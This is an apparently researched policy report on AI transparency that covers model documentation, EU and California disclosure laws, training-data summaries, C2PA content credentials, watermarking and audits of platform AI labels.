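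A model card with every section filled in may still offer no evidence for its claims. *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper by Mahule at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule judged 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. The margin of error on the 38.1% figure is less than five percentage points, so a larger sample of the same kind would probably not look much better. Safety claims, which regulators have most reason to care about, did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

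The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than single documents. In the December 2025 edition, the latest, Wan and colleagues rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. These averages exaggerate the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies revealed least about.

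No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters for every benchmark score in a system card, because a model that was trained on the questions may score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers can get documentation when they insist on it. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque topics.

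Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100 in the same month that Mamirov and colleagues ranked it among the best providers, at about 80%. The scores differ partly because they measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models judge how thoroughly public documents covered each topic, and gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. In Wan and colleagues' index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing and other resources behind a model. A company can write at length about its safety tests and still reveal almost nothing about its training data. Anyone who writes a completeness score into a rule should first check which fields it counts.

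### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 requires a report before a model's release that describes the model's kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The first two sections of Mitchell's model card cover roughly the same material. Large developers must add disclosures connected to their safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

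The law lets a developer redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full information for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and why, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine. In an ordinary model card, a developer can leave a topic out without telling the reader.

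One of the two main kinds of documentation the EU requires is confidential technical documentation. It covers the model's design and size, its training process, data and compute, its energy use and its test results. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand this documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026).

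The second document is a public summary of the training data. The AI Act requires it to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office, so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the general types of data. The second covers each source of data, including public datasets, private datasets, web pages the provider scraped, data from users and synthetic data. The third explains how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

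The form leaves a lot of room for vague answers. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office accepted broad ranges instead of precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. Most of the answers are also free text, which Blankvoort and colleagues found hard to compare.

### A vague entry and a checkable one

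Common Crawl is a nonprofit organization that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives each copy an identifier. Many developers train on it. A typical vague entry in a summary would be:

> We trained the model on publicly available web data, including Common Crawl. We may filter some content.

A newspaper can't tell from this whether the developer had access to its articles, because a page that is in one copy may be missing from another. A checkable entry, for an invented developer, could read:

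> We trained the model on Common Crawl's December 2024 copy, CC-MAIN-2024-51. We also collected pages with our own crawler, ExampleBot, from January to March 2025. List A gives every domain it visited. Before training, we removed all pages from the domains in List B, whose owners had opted out by March 31, 2025.

The newspaper can now search the public index of that copy for its own pages. It can also look for ExampleBot in its server logs and block it in future. If the newspaper opted out in February and isn't in List B, it has grounds to complain. The second entry is only a few sentences longer, and a developer that kept proper records can write it without new research.

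Similar changes would help with safety claims. Readers can't test the claim "The model reliably refuses dangerous requests" as it stands. They could check it if the developer named the model version and the set of requests, and reported how many requests the model refused and who judged the answers. If publishing the requests would be dangerous, the developer can give them to a regulator and publish the rest.

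Even the better entry could be false, and an outsider can seldom find out by questioning the model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. A model may have memorized a text without repeating it, and the same passage often appears in several sources, so a repeated passage may not reveal which one the developer used. Researchers have some methods for testing whether a developer used the data it listed, such as checking whether the model predicts those texts better than texts it was not trained on. Showing that the list is complete is much harder, because nobody knows which unlisted texts to test.

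Shen and colleagues describe a helpful intermediate form of access, in which a person submits a document, such as a book or web page, and the developer must say whether the training data contained it. For copyright, this would be more useful than any general description, and it would reveal little about the rest of the dataset. Somebody would still need access to the data to check that the answers were honest.

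Some critics want documentation to include reasons as well as facts. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of sources doesn't explain why a developer chose them, and that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story. Martino Lena makes a similar point about safety, where developers decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. This would be valuable, but developers could easily invent reasons later. If a developer recorded its stopping rule before testing began, an auditor could compare that rule with the test logs.

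### Before and after the August 2026 deadline

The duty to publish a training-data summary began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until August 2027 to comply. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, including Blankvoort and Pandit, searched for summaries throughout this period.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models thought to lack one |
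|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4 | No count |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

All four of the early summaries came from small or open-source developers. In March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still reported only four providers with summaries. By then the duty had applied for more than seven months, and major developers had released new models without summaries. Days after enforcement began, the lab found summaries from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with one.

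In August, most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find and understand it. The researchers score each summary on up to 242 questions, and each answer earns 0, half a mark or a full mark. They give important questions more weight and leave out those that don't apply to the model.

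A provider could get a lower grade without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues reward developers for filling in optional fields by counting those fields as mandatory. The graders also see only the document, so they can't compare it with the training data.

Most providers' summaries named Common Crawl without the version. The template asks for the domains that a provider crawled, but no provider identified the websites. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Google published one document for a family of models, even where the models differed significantly. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, and published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab notes that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is built on Luna.

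The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Orr makes the same criticism of disclosures under AB 2013, a separate California law on training data that took effect in January 2026. He says OpenAI lists broad categories in its disclosure, such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets, without telling copyright holders whether it used their work.

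This is a fair description of many of the documents, but it isn't a good argument against a mandate. The same duty had applied without penalties for most of a year and had produced four summaries, none from a leading developer. The prospect of fines is the most plausible reason the big companies then published. Some of the increase must have come from new models and better searching, but those can't explain why companies that already owed a summary and had none then published one.

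The deadline got companies to publish something, but did much less to make it detailed. That is unsurprising, because an official can establish in minutes that a document is missing, but needs a legal argument to prove that it isn't "sufficiently detailed". The remedy is to make missing details as easy to spot as a missing document. The template could have separate required fields for the version of each public dataset and the name of each crawler, and software could reject forms that leave any of them blank. Providers could also file a link to each summary with the AI Office so that nobody has to search for it.

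Even a poorly completed form can show what a developer left out. The lab noticed that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. In a voluntary card, xAI could have left out the whole section, and the omission would have been much harder to notice.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now had summaries too. Some of the growth came from Microsoft, which had published summaries for old models, such as 2023's Phi-1, well before the 2027 deadline. But 46 of the 64 graded summaries still had a C or C+ for transparency, and every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a D+ for usefulness. Missing summaries made up about a third of the total in both August and December, but this is only a rough guide because one summary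 can cover several models.

The best grades went to small, open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus, which shows that a developer can complete the template well. OpenAI may find this harder, because a project that trains on public datasets has fewer secrets and faces less legal risk.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Fear of lawsuits is probably the developers' strongest reason. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and Reddit sued it in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. A developer that names its sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. The EU can't accept this as an excuse, since it created the summary partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. But this fear affects what a penalty can achieve. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, so a company with revenue of $50 billion would risk at most $1.5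 billion, and probably much less for a first offense. If the company expected larger copyright claims, a vague summary could cost it less.

Protecting trade secrets is a more respectable reason for withholding details. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. The trade secret argument is stronger for some facts than for others, because a rival could learn a lot from a developer's filtering methods or the exact proportions in which it mixed its data, but very little from the version number of a Common Crawl copy that anybody can download.

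Developers can withhold information from the public and still disclose it to the regulator. The EU's confidential documentation and California's retained originals both let officials see what competitors can't. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor such private disclosure, which can't create public trust by itself. A sound arrangement would use both public and private disclosure, with the regulator comparing a sample of public statements with the confidential records. Developers would then have to be truthful even in entries that outsiders couldn't verify.

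The AI Office has begun to follow up on missing and thin disclosures. Its first information requests included questions about how companies comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The European Commission also contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary. A company that ignores a formal request will receive a second and can be fined for ignoring that too.

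## Attaching an origin record to content and keeping it there

A record of an image's origin has to travel with the image or be recoverable later, because the image leaves its generator within seconds and strangers then copy, crop and repost it. A developer, by contrast, keeps a model's documentation, so a regulator can ask for it long after release. The C2PA standard provides a record that travels with the image, and watermarks offer a way to recover a record later. On the open web, however, very few images carry a record, and platforms ignore many of the records they receive.

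### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street. Before delivering the file, the generator's software builds a Content Credential in four steps.

1. It writes *assertions*, which are short labelled statements about the file. One gives the action that began the file's history, in this case the creation of a new image, along with a code for the type of source. The code for AI output is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
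2. It computes a *hash* of the image, the short fingerprint mentioned earlier, and stores it in another assertion. With the common SHA-256 method the hash is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with the company's secret key. It attaches a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to this signer. A separate timestamp authority confirms the date of signing.
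4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a *manifest* and puts the manifest in the image file.

*Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) describes this structure in more detail. C2PA requires every standard manifest to include a statement about the first action, and a code identifying the content's source when the act of creation itself produces content.

If the user then crops the picture in Photoshop, the old hash no longer matches, so Photoshop writes a second manifest with a new hash and a reference to the earlier version as an "ingredient". The file now holds both manifests, and a reader can follow its history back to the generator. An editing program that doesn't support the standard will either drop the manifest or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches.

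A viewer, meaning any program that checks Content Credentials, goes through the steps in reverse.

| What the viewer does | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one | The image has changed since signing, perhaps only because a website compressed it |
| Checks the signature with the public key | The record has changed, or a different key signed it |
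| Traces the certificate to an authority on the viewer's trust list | The signer may be honest, but nobody the viewer trusts has vouched for it |
| Checks that the certificate was in force at the time of signing | The certificate had expired, or its issuer had withdrawn it |

A manifest that follows the format is "well-formed". It is "valid" if its signature and hash also pass verification, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to the trust list. A person who makes their own certificate can therefore produce a valid manifest but not a trusted one.

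### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves whose key signed the record and that neither the image nor the record has changed since. Under C2PA's current rules, tools sign manifests, so the signature on the flooded street image identifies the company behind the generator, not the person who typed the request.

To put its own name on a picture, a newspaper adds a separate identity statement and signs it with a second certificate. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers that viewers can use to check these statements. It estimates that such a certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and expects most of a newsroom's costs to come from fitting the signing system into its production process.

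Like a notary's stamp, the signature confirms who signed the record, but not that the scene is real or that the assertions are true. If a photographer stages a rescue in the flooded street, the camera will sign the picture just as it would sign a picture of a real rescue. The viewer only reads what the signer's software wrote and never examines the image for signs of AI.

The history in the file may also be incomplete because details such as the time and place of a photograph could endanger the person who took it. The standard lets an editor redact such details and leaves a note that something is missing. Many tools don't support redaction yet, so IPTC advises newsrooms to delete the whole record before publication and write a new one containing only what the publisher will vouch for. This protects sources, but readers then have to trust the publisher about the picture's history before publication.

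The C2PA standard may be most useful for proving that real footage is real. People had hoped it would expose fakes, but *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026) reports from an October 2026 summit on media provenance in Tokyo that broadcasters facing wartime disinformation, such as Ukraine's, now have more need of a way to authenticate real footage.

### Who may sign, and how a signer loses the right

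Since anybody can make a key and a certificate, the scheme depends on who gets onto the trust list. C2PA opened a conformance program in June 2025, which Paquin (2025) described two weeks later as the start of a trusted ecosystem of hardware and software. The program checks that each submitted product follows the specification and meets security requirements. A product must pass before it can sign with a certificate that viewers using C2PA's official list will trust. A publisher can put its own signing software through the program, as IPTC did, or buy a product that has already passed.

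The certificate is the artifact, the conformance requirements are the rule, and the penalty is losing the certificate. No government is involved. To *revoke* a certificate, its issuer announces that viewers should stop accepting it, for example because someone has stolen the key. If someone stole the key in June, viewers can still accept a signature that a timestamp authority dated to May. But if the product was faulty from the beginning, signatures from any date are unsafe, and the issuer has to revoke everything.

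In August 2025, Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera, and within weeks a photographer had got the camera to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture. The picture showed a pug flying an airplane, according to rawveg in *Faking Is Free*. Nobody had broken the cryptography, but the camera had signed an image it should not have signed. In September, Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

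This private enforcement was quick, since a public regulator would barely have opened a case in that time. It was also blunt, because it invalidated honest photographers' signatures along with the one on the pug image. Nikon was acting against itself, with its reputation at stake and the flaw already public. A harder test would be a company that denied a fault in its product, so that C2PA or a certificate authority had to remove the company against its will.

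Losing a certificate is also a milder penalty than a browser warning, which drives visitors away from a website. The image loses, at most, a small icon that few people have ever seen. Revocation therefore matters very little to an app whose users never check, though it matters a good deal to a camera maker that sells authenticity to news agencies.

### Where the record gets lost

C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not protect against someone removing a manifest, its term for the origin record, entirely. But most records disappear without bad intent, and many images never have one.

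Some AI generators do not attach a signed origin record to their output. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Watermarks are not much more common. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can usually choose whether to mark its output.

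The record can also be lost when content is uploaded. Websites shrink pictures to save bandwidth, and the software that does this often discards metadata, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test. A publisher can configure its own systems to keep the record, but it has to sign every size of every picture separately. Manifests also accumulate as a file is edited and make it larger, which gives websites another reason to discard them. In television, Japanese broadcasters can't carry the record in their over-the-air signal. Journalists and technologists at a June 2026 workshop described by Tech Policy Press reported that the standard was difficult to implement because it affects every step of making and publishing content.

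C2PA chose not to make the record harder to remove. IPTC defends this choice, arguing that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons and that forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control over their own files. The choice is reasonable for a technical standard, but it means that whether the record survives depends on the platforms.

Even when a platform receives an intact record, it may not show it to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". LinkedIn displays an icon that users can click to see which tool made the image and who owns the certificate. But it removes the record from the copy it shows, so users can't download the image and check the record independently. They have to trust LinkedIn, even though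 the signature was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Web browsers don't show Content Credentials unless the user installs an extension. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) describes two weeks of using one made by the software company Digimarc. The reviewers found it mostly useless, which they blamed on uneven adoption of the standard rather than on the extension.

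Some evidence suggests that showing the record would make a difference. Trattner and colleagues studied about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway, and found that C2PA labels increased their trust in news platforms. But more trust is an improvement only if people understand how little the labels guarantee, since otherwise they might also trust a signed picture of a staged rescue.

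### Two audits of platform labels

Indicator has twice measured how often the whole process works, from attaching an origin record to labelling the post. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms' owners had all promised to label such content, and the platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%.

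Pinterest had the highest labelling rate of the five platforms, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

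The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit, but the two audits used different mixes of test files, so some of the improvement may come from the change in files.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
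| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's marks, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's images |

The last column comes from IPTC's (2026) analysis of the audit and explains most of the failures. Meta marks its images with an older, unsigned metadata tag that IPTC designed. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest, but follow different versions of the standard. Instagram seems to read only the tag, while LinkedIn reads only the manifest. Pinterest reads both but can't interpret Google's more complex manifests.

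The two scores of 67% therefore probably come from recognizing every file from two companies' tools and none from the third, assuming each company's tools supplied about a third of the test files. On the same assumption, YouTube would have caught only about half of the files from Google, its parent company. Instagram would have received about 35 images from Meta's generator and labelled fewer than half of them.

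The 67% score seems to reflect a few pieces of software that the platforms lack, which would be easier to fix than records getting lost at random somewhere in the system. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. If they had, Instagram could have read the tag on Google's and OpenAI's images, and LinkedIn could have read the manifest on Meta's, without either platform changing anything. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and need only the will.

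Whether a file got a label also depended on the device that Indicator used to upload it, and no published standard can explain why. Both audits tested the easy case, in which well-known companies made the images and nobody tried to remove the marks. Labeling rates for deliberately deceptive content would surely be lower.

### How few images carry a record

The audits started with images that had just come out of an AI tool. IPTC's Metawatch project instead samples images from ordinary websites, including news outlets in Nepal, Chad and Kazakhstan, and counts how many carry a C2PA manifest. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) had a manifest by July 1, 2026, up from 0.09% in mid-May.

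Even this count of 15 overstates how widely the standard is used. Four came from IPTC's own website. Two could no longer pass the viewer's checks, one because the image had changed after signing and the other because the certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, although several have for years sold cameras that can. The sample is too small to show that signed photographs are absent from the news, but they are clearly rare.

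This matters because some supporters of the standard hope that people will eventually treat a missing record as a warning. How much a missing record should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio

P(no record | fake) / P(no record | genuine).

Suppose that 0.22% of genuine images carry a record and that no fakes do. A missing record is then 1/0.9978, or about 1.002, times as likely for a fake as for a genuine image. A reader who thought an image had a 50% chance of being fake should raise that to 50.06% on finding no record. If 90% of genuine images carried one, the ratio would be 10, and the reader should raise the estimate to 91%. The absence of a record is practically no evidence of fakery at present, but it will become much stronger evidence as the standard spreads.

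Wide adoption would also disadvantage people who have good reasons not to sign their content, because, as the World Privacy Forum points out, a missing record can count against content. A witness who films police violence on an old phone would look suspicious, as a forger would, because the video has no origin record.

### Watermarks as a backup

Watermarks provide a backup when an image loses its metadata. Google's Gemini adds both a C2PA manifest and the company's SynthID watermark to the images it generates, and OpenAI has also adopted SynthID. The watermark changes pixels too slightly for people to notice, but a matching detector can find the changes.

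Google keeps SynthID's method secret, but Meta's Pixel Seal, which Nemecek and colleagues used in their experiments, shows how detection can work. Pixel Seal hides a 256-bit message in the image. The detector reads 256 bits from the image and counts how many match the original message. An unmarked image should match about half the bits by chance, while a marked one should match nearly all, or somewhat fewer after compression or cropping. Nemecek and colleagues count the watermark as present if at least 192 bits (75%) match. If an unmarked image's bits behaved like fair coin tosses, the chance of reaching 192 would be less than one in 10¹⁵. Real detectors don't fit that assumption exactly, and IPTC warns that all current methods sometimes miss a mark or find one that isn't there.

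A message this short can't contain a whole manifest, but it can contain a reference number. The generator stores a copy of the manifest in an online database under that number. If a platform strips the manifest from the flooded-street image, a viewer can read the number from the pixels and fetch the copy. C2PA calls this a *soft binding*. A thumbnail of the original, stored with the manifest, lets a person confirm that the manifest belongs to the image. A fingerprint based on the picture's appearance can also be used to find the manifest, without altering any pixels. Unlike the hash in the manifest, the fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone resizes the image. Both methods require somebody to pay for the database for as long as people might want to check the image.

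The main drawback of watermarks is that they are much less open than signatures. Anyone can check a C2PA signature with free software, but only a detector built on the SynthID method can find a SynthID mark. If Google published the method, attackers could use it to remove the mark. Adobe did publish its own system, TrustMark, but IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss. Each company therefore has its own watermark and detector, and a viewer has to query every registered system in turn to check thoroughly. One proposal is to add a simple open watermark that identifies which private system to query, but C2PA has not yet added this to its specification.

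Even secret watermarks can be removed. Researchers have shown that generative AI can strip out a broad class of invisible watermarks while leaving the picture looking much the same. Watermarks protect an origin record against accidental loss much better than against someone determined to remove it. The record and the watermark can also contradict each other, so viewers should check them together.

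A trusted signature is strong evidence of a file's origin, a watermark match is slightly weaker, and a similar-looking fingerprint is weaker still. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends research into displays that show viewers which signals are high-confidence and which are lower-confidence. A single "AI" badge doesn't let viewers tell a confirmed record from a guess.

### RAND's criticism and the coalition's reply

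In June 2025 three researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, published a commentary called *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. According to Wersényi and Koech, they criticized C2PA's threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. C2PA had not updated the threat model since version 1.0 of the standard in January 2022, months before the public got access to image generators that could produce convincing pictures from a sentence of text. An analysis of attacks from that time would be a poor guide to the present. Wersényi and Koech add that the criticism exposes a conflict between C2PA's push for transparency and the safety of vulnerable creators.

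The closest the coalition has come to a reply is a paper it published that September to answer common questions. In it, C2PA (2025) describes an opt-in system and accepts that Content Credentials are not a cure-all. This answers the charge of overpromising fairly well, at least for the coalition's own statements. It does not address the outdated threat model, although Wersényi and Koech report that the standard's technical roadmap includes strengthening the model against AI attacks.

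IPTC, which promotes the C2PA standard, says that recent versions have fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that the underlying technology is the same public-key cryptography that protects online banking. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) still concluded that the specifications fall short of the security goals C2PA claims for them.

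Both sides can be partly right, because a system can fail even when its cryptography is sound. Banks protect customers with more than encryption. They also check who opens an account, watch for fraud and usually refund the victim. The equivalents for an image are vetting signers, revoking certificates promptly and displaying the origin record clearly, which C2PA has had the least time to build. The Nikon failure was also of this kind.

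Making the standard opt-in lets C2PA make a promise it can keep, but it also means that C2PA can discipline only the companies that want its certificates. It can't compel a company to sign what its generator produces, or a platform that reads the record to show it to users.

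## Giving each company in the content chain a legal duty

Only a law can compel the AI companies and platforms that C2PA has no power over. California has gone furthest in assigning legal duties, with separate ones for AI companies, their licensees, platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers. The EU, China and India divide them differently.

### California's law in three stages

SB 942, passed in 2024, placed duties on the companies that make AI generators. In October 2025, AB 853 added duties for the other companies in the chain and postponed the start of the whole act from January to August 2, 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), the delay was meant to match the EU's timetable and give companies more time to build the technology. SB 1000 rewrote the generator companies' duties on September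 30, 2026, with immediate effect.

An AI company must now put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio clip its system creates or alters, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover text. SB 942 covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a two-person startup with a public image generator has the same duty as Google. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000* (2026) says that marking costs little compared with developing a model, and that the duty should also cover people who download and modify open-source systems.

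Under California's exception, minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the color do not count as altering an image. This line is hard to draw. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI", and the label appeared on genuine photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that photographers complained and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". California's exception might not have covered those photographs, because Generative Fill does more than adjust what is already there.

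The platforms' duties start on January 1, 2027, and apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires these companies to check files for origin data in a recognized format, tell users clearly whether there is any, and let users inspect it. The act requires all three, although the Senate committee's analysis lists them as alternatives. Platforms also may not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. LinkedIn, which displays the data but removes it from the image file, will probably have to stop removing it.

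These duties do not require a platform to recognize AI content that arrives without a mark. If the generator never marked a video, or somebody removed the mark before upload, the platform has nothing to show users. A proprietary watermark such as Google's SynthID may also fall outside the duty, since platforms only have to look for data that follows a widely adopted specification.

From the same date, a site that offers models for download may not knowingly provide a generator that doesn't mark its output. Recording devices first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028, including cameras, phones and voice recorders, must offer a hidden mark, switched on by default, that gives the maker, the device and the time. People will keep using older cameras, so genuine photographs without the mark will remain common for years.

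The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation. Each day of non-compliance by an AI company, platform or camera maker is a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a company that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford. The total would be far higher if each unmarked image also counted as a violation, but the act doesn't specify whether it does.

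### Why the detection tool became a verification tool

SB 942 required each large provider to offer the public a free "AI detection tool". The tool had to report only whether the provider's own system had made or altered a file, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out. Someone who uploaded a Midjourney image to OpenAI's tool and got a negative result might have assumed from the name that the tool could judge any picture, and concluded that the image was a real photograph.

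SB 1000 renamed the software a "disclosure verification tool", which is a better description because it looks for a mark the provider had to insert and reports what it finds. According to Morrison Foerster, providers may now rely on a third party's tool and set reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use. A shared tool could save a journalist from visiting a dozen websites to check one picture. Limits on access make sense because a forger with unlimited use could keep altering an image until the tool no longer detected the mark.

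Many of the tools did not exist when the duty began in August. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies with enough users to fall under the original law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company's tool recognized every test image from its own generator. Neither Meta nor Google answered when a reporter asked whether they were complying.

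The companies had known about the original duty for almost two years, though some may have been waiting for SB 1000, which was already before the Assembly and would let them use somebody else's tool. The existing tools' poor results are also harder to excuse, because each tool only had to find marks that its own company had designed or chosen.

SB 1000 also dropped a duty to offer users an optional visible label. Legislators had heard that such labels were easy to fake, and that viewers might assume anything unlabelled was real. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, told the Senate committee of reports that offenders label real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated, expecting investigators to turn to other files first. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected, arguing that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.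 Washington State's version of the law kept the visible option. California probably lost little protection against deception, because a user who wanted to deceive people would have left the label off.

### The clock for a non-compliant licensee

Many apps use an image generator licensed from the company that developed it. A licensee could change the software so that it no longer adds the mark. SB 1000 sets deadlines for dealing with this. Suppose the provider learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a licensee has made such a change.

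1. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later, the provider must either end the licensee's permission to use the system or notify the licensee that it is breaking the law.
2. If the provider sends the notice at that moment, the licensee has 96 hours, until 9 a.m. the next Monday. By then it must have restored the mark or stopped using the system, including any modified copies, and told the provider which it did.
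3. If the licensee sends no report, or admits that it did neither, the provider must report it to the attorney general.

An unmarked generator can therefore stay in use for a week after the provider finds out that it is unmarked. SB 942 was stricter on paper because it required the provider to revoke the license within 96 hours, and a March 2026 draft of SB 1000 would have cut this to 48 hours. The final version of SB 1000 is more practical because a licensee that broke the mark by accident can repair it without losing its product, and a provider that would rather not cut off a paying customer can send a notice instead.

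The time limit starts only when the provider learns of the change, and the law expressly exempts providers from monitoring or investigating their licensees, so a provider that doesn't check may never have to act. The licensee also reports on itself, so a false claim to have restored the mark could end the matter. TechNet, a technology industry group, still thought the bill left too much of the policing to model developers. Outsiders can at least easily test an app that many people use, and a journalist who found unmarked images could trigger the time limit by sending the evidence to the provider.

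### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, meaning realistic fake footage or images of people, places or events, and must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest. A deployer doesn't have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. People who post a deepfake for non-professional reasons are not deployers and have no duty under the article.

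A hidden mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty. Rijo cites guidance from IAB Austria, an advertising industry body, under which neither Content Credentials nor SynthID counts as the visible label that some advertisements need. According to the same guidance, the duty usually falls on the advertising agency rather than its client.

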